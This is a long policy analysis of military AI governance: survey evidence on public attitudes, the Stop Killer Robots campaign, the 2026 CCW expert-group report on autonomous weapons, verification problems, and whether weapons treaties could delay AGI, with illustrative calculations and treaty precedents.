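A conjoint experiment reduces the influence of any single question. People choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers calculate how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal could aim at safety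 or innovation, come from governments or technology companies, and apply nationally or internationally.

A proposal's aim mattered most. People chose a proposal about 56% of the time if it was for safety and 44% if it was for innovation, a gap of 12 points. The other two features each made a difference of about three points, with people favouring governments and international rules. The preference for safety was just as strong for warfare, and the preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

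China and the United States, the countries that matter most to an arms race, were the exceptions. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. In China, even the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. These results combine all three subjects, so opinion on military AI alone may differ.

Lundgren and Tallberg also did not mention a rival in their proposals, so people who chose safety were giving up some innovation in the abstract without having to accept that China would have better weapons. Horowitz's results give reason to doubt that they would still choose safety if they had to accept that. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were not very hopeful about cooperation. The published answers imply that, on average, they saw about a 43% chance that the United States and China could cooperate on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

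### What the killer-robots campaign changed

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched its campaign for a ban in April 2013. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers, joined by Hawking and Musk, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing such weapons, a global arms race was virtually inevitable.

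Two years later, the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, and people watched it millions of times online.

Scharre criticised the film at the time. He thought defences against small drones were more practical than it implied, and that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such weapons in a form that terrorists could easily get. Russell and his colleagues replied that the technology was close enough to justify a treaty before anyone manufactured it at scale.

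The campaign clearly attracted attention, but its effect on diplomacy is harder to separate from other influences. The CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after the coalition's launch, so the coalition may have contributed to that decision. The open letter and film came too late to influence it. By 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted 30 countries that wanted a ban. More than 120 have since supported negotiations on a binding treaty, and large majorities in the UN General Assembly have voted for resolutions on the subject.

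This growth is only partly due to the campaign. The ICRC called for new binding rules in 2021, and the war in Ukraine then made the weapons seem less hypothetical. A treaty is also easy to support for a country that has no large autonomous weapons programme to give up.

The major powers kept buying autonomous military systems during the campaign. The 2012 US directive set conditions for developing autonomous weapons but did not prohibit them, and the Pentagon kept that approach when it revised the directive in January 2023. That August it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its growing budget requests for autonomy give no sign that a decade of campaigning had held it back. It might have bought even more without the campaign, but nobody can observe what it would have done.

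The campaign could instead have made armies more interested in autonomous weapons. The open letter described them as cheap, easy to mass-produce and free of scarce raw materials, and a similar description attracted Zawahiri to biological weapons. But the main military programmes have other explanations. The American directive came before the coalition's launch, and the Third Offset before the open letter. Islamic State was already dropping grenades from small commercial drones in Iraq before *Slaughterbots* appeared. In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a practical reason to make drones more autonomous.

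China is a less certain case because its surge of military writing on AI began at about the time of the letter. Kania, however, links the surge to the Third Offset and AlphaGo, not to campaigners. The lack of anything like Zawahiri's memo is some evidence against a backfire, though much military planning is secret and officials seldom record what first caught their attention.

### The people the surveys leave out

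Nearly all of this evidence is about the public, but any backfire of the kind Chalmers and others feared would happen among officials and developers. Voters can reward a government for restraint or punish it for weakness, but they do not approve drone programmes or decide to train a larger model. The officials and developers who do may already know what rivals are building, and they expect to be blamed if their country or company falls behind.

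A few groups in the surveys are somewhat closer to those decisions, and their views differ. Carpenter found the strongest opposition to autonomous weapons among active-duty troops. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. But soldiers do not choose what the army buys, and most managers have nothing to do with AI.

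The best evidence about developers is the case of Google's work on Project Maven. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the work. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, so alarm about military AI restrained a leading developer for a time. The company dropped the promise in February 2025, and its Gemini model was on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform by the end of that year.

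A better test would give different warnings to defence officials, legislators' staff and AI engineers, then ask them to divide a budget or choose a release date. Even that could miss the most important reaction, because experiments usually compare averages. The warnings about superhuman AI that Altman and Musk had absorbed by 2015 may have left most readers unmoved or made them more cautious. If one person in 500 had responded to a warning by deciding to start an AI company, the race would have had another competitor, but the averages in Zhang and Dafoe's groups would hardly have changed.

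## What the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would cover

Governments have not yet decided whether an international instrument on autonomous weapons will be legally binding, but an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years drafting much of its likely content. The drafts indicate which kinds of military AI the rules would cover.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

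Most proposals would ban the worst autonomous weapons and limit how armies may use the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The ICRC favours a strict version that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, but a heat sensor may not distinguish them from soldiers who are still fighting.

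The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting them to targets that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military target only because of how they are using it. A sensor may not be able to detect that use. Under these rules, an army could send a drone to look for radars in an empty stretch of desert for an hour, but not to look for infantry.

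In December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had a draft that would ban autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It would also ban using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The draft did not include a ban on targeting people.

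For all other autonomous weapons, the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to provide this through several measures:

- limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks
- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- safeguards against the weapon significantly changing its own mission, for example through machine learning during an operation
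- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself

The bans would have changed little, because indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, whether or not they are autonomous. The restrictions would have mattered more. For example, a commander who wanted drones to search a whole province for a week would have had to justify the size of the area and the length of the search.

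### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United States considered the shared definition of an autonomous weapon one of the two main advances, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group kept the core of its earlier definition but had to settle how specific a human's choice of target must be.

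The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the definition applies in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. If a commander sets a weapon to attack tanks and the weapon selects which ones, it meets the definition. If the planners have already picked out a particular formation, that is a "specific group of targets", which appears to put the weapon outside the definition.

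American policy makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) explains that the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Many guided missiles fall into this category. The similarity may have made the definition easier for the US government to accept.

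To reach consensus, the group also dropped some of the limits in its earlier drafts. One paragraph had asked states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. The chair deleted it the day before the group finished. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations.

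The wording on human control also changed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States had objected to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because it was a new term and not a requirement of existing law. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The delegations that praised the result a week later described the wording as "control and human judgment", and Italy said that people could exercise it "directly or indirectly". Under that wording, a government could argue that software provides the control by keeping a weapon within preset limits, as long as a human judged those limits acceptable beforehand.

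Delegations disagreed about how much of the two-tier design remained in the report. France and Spain said that it still combined prohibitions with regulations, while Cuba said that the prohibitions were gone. Brazil said that the report no longer included the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, or the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. France also said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission were missing.

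These accounts are compatible if the remaining prohibitions mostly restate existing law. Türkiye said for the record that it read "must" in the report as referring only to obligations each state already had. The report is therefore better evidence of what the major military powers will tolerate than of what a strong treaty would contain.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called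 the outcome a missed opportunity.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed immediate treaty negotiations. Their main legal argument is that the laws of war place duties on states and people, not machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a weapon picks the wrong target. Austria also warned that without a treaty, countries might interpret the law differently. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaign groups wanted negotiators to finish within a year, before armies came to depend on the weapons.

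Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applied to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It expected the weapons to reduce harm to civilians and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Israel, which makes the Harpy, has argued in past sessions that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

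The United States also considers existing law sufficient, but it was willing to spend several years spelling out how that law applies. It proposed smaller groups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their practices. These measures would give armies clearer guidance without committing the United States to new limits.

China's position was more ambiguous. In September it supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, such as those that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn in unexpected ways. Armies have little reason to want such weapons, so China could support the ban without giving up the systems it is developing.

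In October, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 of the UN's 193 member states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But a vote for a resolution commits a government to very little. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 66 of them were parties to the convention.

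A single objection can block a decision in the CCW, even if most countries support it. Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly instead, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after three countries blocked consensus on it. But a treaty without the main military powers might do little to change their weapons. Singapore warned in September that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa, which wants a binding treaty, also opposed moving the talks out of the CCW.

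### Four systems

The definitions can be tested on four examples: a drone that searches an area for radars and attacks those it finds, software that ranks targets for an officer, a frontier model that helps break into an enemy's network, and the training of a larger general-purpose model.

| System | Who chooses the target | Meets the September definition? | Likely effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
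| Radar-hunting drone | The drone | Yes | Human control, probably with limits on area, time and targets |
| Target-ranking software | The officer | No | None, unless the army links it directly to a weapon |
| Frontier model in a cyber operation | The operators or the model | Almost certainly not | None |
| Training a larger model | Nobody, as there is no target | No | None |

The drone meets the definition because its commander specifies only a class of targets, and the drone selects which radar to hit. The rules would probably restrict it rather than ban it. An army that could predict where the drone would fly, how long it would search and what its sensor would mistake for a radar could keep using it. If engineers retrained the same drone to look for people, the ICRC's proposal would ban it, but the expert group's December draft would not have banned it for that reason alone.

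Suppose the ranking software goes through a day's drone video, lists 200 possible targets and puts the most valuable at the top. An officer approves 20 of them, and artillery crews fire. The software may have influenced every choice, but a human made the selection, so it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only in the use of autonomous weapons.

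If the army instead connected the list to a group of armed drones and removed the officer, the model and the drones would together meet the December definition, which covers weapons and other components that work together. The model could be identical in both cases, so an army could keep the most capable part of the system outside the rules by having someone approve each attack.

In the cyber operation, a frontier model finds a flaw in the software of an air-defence network and writes a program that shuts the network down. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and the expert group's definition requires at least one weapon. A government might argue that a program that wrecks a generator is a weapon, since the December draft included systems that damage objects without killing anyone, but the negotiators did not write these rules for hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy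 on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) noted that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons explicitly excluded autonomous cyber systems. The 2023 revision of the policy kept that exclusion.

The proposed rules are least relevant to the training run. A company could use ten times as much computing power as before to train a model that is much better at planning, programming and analysing images, without selecting or attacking a target. The deleted paragraph on manufacturing would not have applied either, because it concerned only autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. If an army later built the model into a drone, lawyers would review the drone, not the training run.

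Negotiators intended to leave civilian AI alone. In 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that their measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to them. In September 2026 India likewise asked that any future framework not impede legitimate research and development. Türkiye wanted the record to show that the report did not affect industrial work or require states to share source code or training data.

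### Why compliance is hard to check

A drone might draw a box around a vehicle on its operator's screen and wait for a tap before attacking. A small software change could let it attack without the tap whenever it classifies the vehicle as a tank with at least 90% confidence. The hardware would stay the same. An army could make the change after an inspector's visit and reverse it before the next one.

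*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, but their warhead arrangements differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet give results that experts would generally accept as proof.

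In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to detect a violation. If the technology is deeply integrated, a close inspection also reveals secrets about other weapons and industries. Agreement is hardest when both problems occur.

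An intercontinental missile in a silo is relatively easy to control by this standard, since satellites can spot the silo and few civilian objects resemble it. Autonomous weapons have both problems. Inspectors would have to distinguish a drone that waits for approval from an otherwise identical drone that does not, which is even harder than telling a military drone from a civilian one. They would also need to examine target-recognition software that the army may also use in missiles and intelligence work. A rival who studied that software could learn how to fool it, much as the enemy in DARPA's example defeated a radar because it owned the same model.

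The expert group has not tried to solve this problem. Its December draft left each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. States could choose to share their practices, and the draft provided for no international inspections.

One partial solution is to check attacks afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record the data and human decisions behind each use of force, and calculate a short code from every record. Changing the record would change the code. A government could hand over the codes at the time and keep the records secret, then open one if another country questioned an attack. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the record since, but they couldn't confirm that the government had recorded every attack or that the operator had looked at the target before approving the attack.

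The scale of an attack can also be evidence that people did not carefully review each target. If 5,000 drones strike different vehicles within ten minutes and the army has only 50 operators, each operator would have to approve ten attacks a minute, or one every six seconds. That is too little time for careful judgement, so outside observers could reasonably conclude that the drones were choosing targets themselves or that the approvals were a formality. This method would detect autonomous attacks by a large swarm, but not by a single drone that lost its radio link and attacked anyway.

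Some agreements have worked without inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Center for a New American Security, finds that arms control succeeds when states want a limit and can put it into practice. Military value matters most, since states rarely give up a weapon that offers a unique advantage. A workable limit also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, a practical way for armies to comply, and enough transparency to reveal cheating. It helps if only a few countries need to agree for the limit to work.

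The CCW's own ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that dazzle them temporarily, so armies gave up little. States at first tried to respect the limits set on submarines before the world wars, but those limits failed because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the rules required, lost its main protection.

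Autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than blinding lasers in this respect. A rule requiring a human to approve each attack would make a drone useless when its communications are jammed, which is when the army most needs it. Many countries and armed groups can also build small drones, so an agreement between a few powers would not be enough. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer than a general duty of human control, and armies could still use the weapons against tanks and radars, so it might hold up better in wartime. CNAS argues that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. That fear would help enforce a rule on autonomous weapons only if countries could tell when an enemy had broken it.

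### National and voluntary rules

Governments can also adopt rules for themselves. The most detailed is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which applies to the design, development, acquisition, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (annotated text, CNAS 2023). It therefore covers earlier stages of development than the expert group's report, from which the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing.

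The Pentagon's directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although some defensive systems are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 revision added a working group to support the reviews. Because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress, the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress or a foreign government.

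Some international principles are broader than the proposed weapons rules. Since 2023, governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also discuss decision-support systems and other military AI that does not fire weapons. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed 20 non-binding principles. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

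## How weapons rules might slow AGI

None of the weapons rules that governments have discussed would limit the training of larger general-purpose models, so any effect on AGI would be indirect. Rules could reduce what armies spend on AI or make rivals less afraid of each other. They could also set a precedent for limiting what machines may do, or create institutions and inspection methods that a later agreement on AGI could reuse.

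### Less military demand

Suppose a treaty stops an army from buying drones that search for people. The army cancels its order, the contractor needs fewer engineers and chips, and some research never happens. This slows the development of AGI if part of that research would have helped general AI and the money and engineers do not move to another AI project.

The evidence suggests that weapons rules would slow AGI only slightly. Kyle Bogosian, a writer who had served in an artillery unit, argued against a ban on AI weapons after Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN for one in August 2017. He thought AGI would have so many uses that restricting it in one or two areas would probably make little difference, because countries would still want it for their economies, which pay for their armies. He added that, as far as outsiders could tell, no military was at the cutting edge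 of AI, and that armies were mostly trying to adopt techniques from universities and companies. Language models later reached the Pentagon and the PLA in this way, which supports his argument.

The treaties that are easiest to negotiate would also reduce demand for military AI the least. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre (2020) proposed starting with weapons that are easy to abuse and give major powers little advantage, such as the tiny killer drones in the film *Slaughterbots*. Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which released the film. He noted that few if any manufacturers were making money from such weapons. That makes a ban easier to agree on, but it also means a ban would cut little or no current military spending.

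### Less fear of a rival

If two governments each had good evidence that the other's drones stayed within a limit, each would have less reason to respond to those drones. In Richardson's terms, their reaction coefficients would fall. The governments might then put less pressure on their AI companies to hurry.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how uncertainty has the opposite effect. Policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little. Rivals may then invest in response, and governments may even look for conflicts in which to test the weapons.

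Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary international forum in which states would agree on how to test military AI. One test might check whether a targeting model trained on pictures of forests still recognises vehicles in a desert. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, without having to reveal sensitive details. They prefer a forum to a treaty because its members could revise the standards as the technology changed.

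Shared tests could reassure a neighbour that worries about accidents, but they would do less for one that worries about an attack, since a drone that has passed its tests is a more reliable weapon. The neighbour would also have to trust another government's account of the results.

It is even less clear that reassurance about drones would slow AGI. An American official might stop worrying about Chinese drones and still want the United States to build AGI first, because AGI could bring wealth and power that drones could not. China's response to the Third Offset suggests that fear can spread from weapons to AI in general, but nobody has shown that reassurance spreads the same way.

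### Aguirre's argument for a precedent

Aguirre does not claim that a weapons treaty would slow AGI directly. He calls the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing AGI, as well as a precedent for it, and lists seven parallels between the two:

- Competitors can easily fall into a race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces will inevitably be involved in autonomous weapons, and may be involved in AGI.
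- National governments will inevitably be involved in autonomous weapons, and are likely to be involved in AGI.
- Secrecy and information hazards are likely.
- There are serious questions about ethics and responsibility, which are perhaps more obvious for weapons.
- People may be unable to predict or control what the system does.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

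The last parallel is easiest to see with weapons. A crude drone might mistake a bus for a troop carrier. A much better drone would rarely make that mistake, but a government could use it to hunt down members of an ethnic group.

Aguirre's political argument starts from the idea that arms races are easy to lose and hard to win. A country can lose by failing to compete or by competing until the race endangers everyone. If rivals avoided a race in autonomous weapons, they would have an example of restraint that served each of them better than competition would have.

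Aguirre also thinks countries cannot create the institutions for governing AGI at short notice. Organisations such as the OECD already work on AI policy, but they usually leave out military questions because this makes agreement easier. They therefore get no practice with the disputes over national power that would dominate the most dangerous kind of AGI race. He considered autonomous weapons the easiest place for military powers to get that practice. The weapons were unpopular, had few corporate lobbyists behind them, and worried AI researchers. When researchers voted on proposed principles for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support.

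Autonomous weapons could also give developers early practice with technical problems that AGI would raise. A weapon that kills effectively is much easier to build than one that reliably follows the laws of war. Its designers also have to decide whether it can refuse an order. A weapon that cannot refuse would let a commander carry out a massacre without finding soldiers willing to take part, while one that can refuse might reject a lawful order.

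The problem gets harder when autonomous weapons fight each other. An army wants its drones to be predictable, but an enemy can defeat drones whose behavior it can predict. Both sides therefore have reasons to make their weapons faster and less predictable, until people can no longer step in. Competing developers of AGI might face the same conflict between keeping control of a system and gaining an advantage with it.

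Aguirre also wants a treaty for two reasons that don't depend on AGI. He expects swarms of small drones to become weapons of mass destruction. If a drone costs $100, delivery costs another $100, and half the attacks fail, an attacker would spend $400 per death, or $40 million to kill 100,000 people. He also fears that autonomous weapons will make nuclear war more likely. Suppose that using machines instead of soldiers saves 50,000 lives in a war, and that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people. The machines would cause more deaths than they prevented, on average, if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 40,000.

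### Bogosian's objections

Bogosian, writing as kbog (2019), had already defended autonomous weapons at length in *On AI weapons*. He raised several objections in the comments on Aguirre's post, and Aguirre replied.

Bogosian first objected that a ban would prevent useful practice in designing safe AI. He expected armies to build autonomous weapons to very high standards, because the weapons would make decisions about killing under the scrutiny of ethics panels and international watchdogs. Civilian developers could then adopt some of the same methods. He also did not want to help bring about a ban on AGI, because he wanted people to develop it responsibly.

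Aguirre replied that he instead wanted states to practise deciding together what people should not delegate to machines, and enforcing the decision. Engineers would still have plenty to work on, he said, because hardly anyone wanted to ban non-lethal autonomous weapons or defences against lethal ones.

Aguirre has the better argument about lost practice. The rules being discussed in Geneva would leave most autonomous weapons legal, and Scharre told Rodriguez that a total ban is unrealistic because armies have such strong reasons to want the weapons. Armies also keep many test results secret, so civilian developers might learn little from them. But Bogosian's comment about AGI exposes a weakness in the precedent. Countries that wanted to pause AGI would need an example of agreeing not to build something, while a treaty requiring human control over autonomous weapons is an example of building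 a technology under supervision.

Bogosian also doubted that people could learn much about AGI from earlier treaties. He pointed to the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines and so, technically, a type of autonomous weapon. He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether people had learned anything from it that would help them coordinate on AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a better comparison, and that governments had learned something from it about controlling a dangerous technology.

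The Ottawa Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention offer lessons for AGI, but most are warnings. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty, and in 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it. All three powers belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and an effective agreement on AGI would also have to include them. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

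Bogosian's third objection was that countries would surely find it easier to agree on other subjects, such as civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connectivity. He wrote that autonomous weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers in 2020, but that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre answered that few people cared about a treaty on internet connectivity, and that one would prove little. He wanted to show that countries could agree on something that mattered to their armed forces.

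Bogosian's prediction has held up well, since the war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable to armies. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the November conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. By the time of the conference, the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI in general. This was easier to agree on, but it does not require either army to give anything up, so it does not meet Aguirre's test.

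Another reader thought AGI had a good chance of coming from scientific or commercial work, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that work on autonomous weapons would be less relevant, and less of a precedent, if AGI developed mostly in the private sector. Frontier models have mostly come from private companies, although governments are more involved now than in 2020.

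The same reader worried that a complicated treaty with little effect would use up goodwill needed for later AI rules. Aguirre doubted that agreements use up goodwill in this way, and expected each one to make the next easier.

### Institutions and inspection methods

A weapons agreement could help AGI negotiators even if they never cited it as a precedent, because it might leave behind trained inspectors, tested methods and definitions that governments already accept.

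In nuclear arms control, governments have given existing agencies the job of checking new treaties. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and later gave it the job of checking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed in 1968. In 1988 the United States created an agency to handle inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later gave it work under other treaties, including the ban on chemical weapons.

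Some of the work on military AI could carry over to AGI. The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a substantial update to a weapon's AI, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive does not define "substantial". AGI regulators would also need to decide which updates call for a new review, because companies keep changing their models after release. If armies worked out how much retraining makes old test results unreliable, regulators could start from their answer.

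The record-keeping system that Gubrud and Altmann designed for attacks could also work for training runs. A company would give inspectors a code for each training log and open the log if another country accused the company of breaking a limit. The method would not reveal training runs that the company had never recorded, just as it would not reveal unrecorded attacks.

How much weapons rules might slow AGI depends on which systems they cover. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a human. Their definition is much broader than the one diplomats agreed on in September 2026, and would include language models that help officers choose targets. Inspectors would therefore gain experience with general-purpose models, whose behaviour is harder to test than a drone's. Simmons-Edler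 and colleagues would also ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers.

Other parts of an AGI agreement would need new methods. An inspector who can check whether a drone waits for approval may not know how to find a hidden data centre or measure how much computing power a company has used. The drafts from Geneva also did not provide for international inspectors, so AGI negotiators may have no inspectorate to take over.

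### An illustrative calculation

No one has measured how much weapons rules would delay AGI. The numbers below are assumptions, used to compare the effect of lower demand with the effect of a precedent.

Suppose that 2% of the world's AI funding comes from armed forces and that a rule removes a quarter of it. Suppose also that progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to funding, which means that a 1% fall in funding slows progress by 0.5%. An elasticity below 1 is plausible because laboratories would probably drop their least promising projects first. The slowdown is then

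0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

After five years, AI would be less than five days behind where it would otherwise have been.

The 2% is the share of AI funding that comes from the military. Scharre put the share of US military spending that goes to AI at about 1%.

Now suppose instead that the rule does nothing to funding but makes it more likely that countries will later agree to pause AGI development for five years. If it raises the chance of a pause by two percentage points, the expected delay is

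0.02 × 5 years = 0.1 years, or about 36 days

| Assumptions | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| **Lower demand, as above** | Under 5 days |
| Military share of funding is 10% | 23 days |
| Rule removes all military funding | 18 days |
| Elasticity is 1 | 9 days |
| **Precedent, as above** | 36 days |
| Chance of a pause rises by 0.2 points | 4 days |
| Chance of a pause rises by 10 points | 6 months |
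| Pause lasts one year | 7 days |
| Chance of a pause falls by 2 points | AGI arrives 36 days sooner |

Changing any one assumption about demand still leaves the delay from lost funding at less than a month. The precedent matters much more, but it could make a later pause either more or less likely, since a failed treaty might convince governments that limits on AI are hopeless. Under the original demand assumptions, the rule would only have to raise the chance of a pause by a quarter of a percentage point for the precedent to cause as much delay as the lost funding. Whether weapons rules would noticeably delay AGI therefore depends almost entirely on how much they raise the chance of a later pause, which is the hardest number to estimate.

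Lower military demand could have a large effect if it led companies to cut their own research spending. Moretti and his co-authors found that a 10% rise in government research funding led companies to spend about 5% more. If this also worked in reverse, cutting military AI funding by a quarter would reduce company spending by 12.5% and delay AGI by almost four months. But a cut of that size to the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would have been about $50 billion. These companies seem very unlikely to give up that much investment because armies were buying fewer drones.

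The calculation leaves out fear of rivals because there is no good basis for estimating its effect. To match the 36 days of delay from the precedent, reduced fear of rivals would have to slow AI progress by 2% for five years, eight times the assumed effect of lower demand. Inspection methods do not need a separate estimate because they would cause delay mainly by making a pause easier to agree on and enforce.

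The expected delay of 36 days is an average of very different outcomes. With a two-point increase, the rule makes no difference to AGI in 49 cases out of 50 and delays it by five years in the other. Someone who thinks safety researchers need several more years might prefer this small chance of a long delay to a guaranteed 36 days, which would hardly help the researchers.

### Has one treaty led to another?

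The history of chemical and biological weapons somewhat supports Aguirre's view that agreements build on each other. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but it let countries keep making and storing them, and many countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention banned possession of biological weapons, and its parties promised to continue negotiating about chemical ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and added inspectors. Both conventions refer to the Geneva Protocol, so the negotiators saw themselves as continuing earlier work.

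States banned the possession of biological weapons 47 years after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and of chemical weapons 68 years after it. Before the chemical weapons ban, Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia and Iraq used it against Iran.

The precedent set by the Geneva Protocol was only one cause of the later treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention became possible as the Cold War ended, and Iraq's gas attacks had made the issue more urgent. Negotiators might have reached both treaties without the protocol, though they would have had less to build on.

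Other treaties followed one another more quickly.

| Earlier treaty | Later treaty | Years between | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Strategic nuclear weapons (START I), 1991 | 4 | On-site inspections |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 8 | A ban on military bases |
| Landmines (Ottawa Treaty), 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | 11 | Willing countries negotiating outside the CCW |
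| Biological weapons, 1972 | Chemical weapons, 1993 | 21 | A promise to continue negotiating |

These pairs make precedent look more powerful than it is, because the table includes only cases where a second treaty exists. In 1899, for example, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but this did not lead to a ban on bombing from aeroplanes. The ICRC cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as evidence that a treaty on autonomous weapons could work. These bans are good evidence that countries can ban a weapon, but weaker evidence that one ban causes the next.

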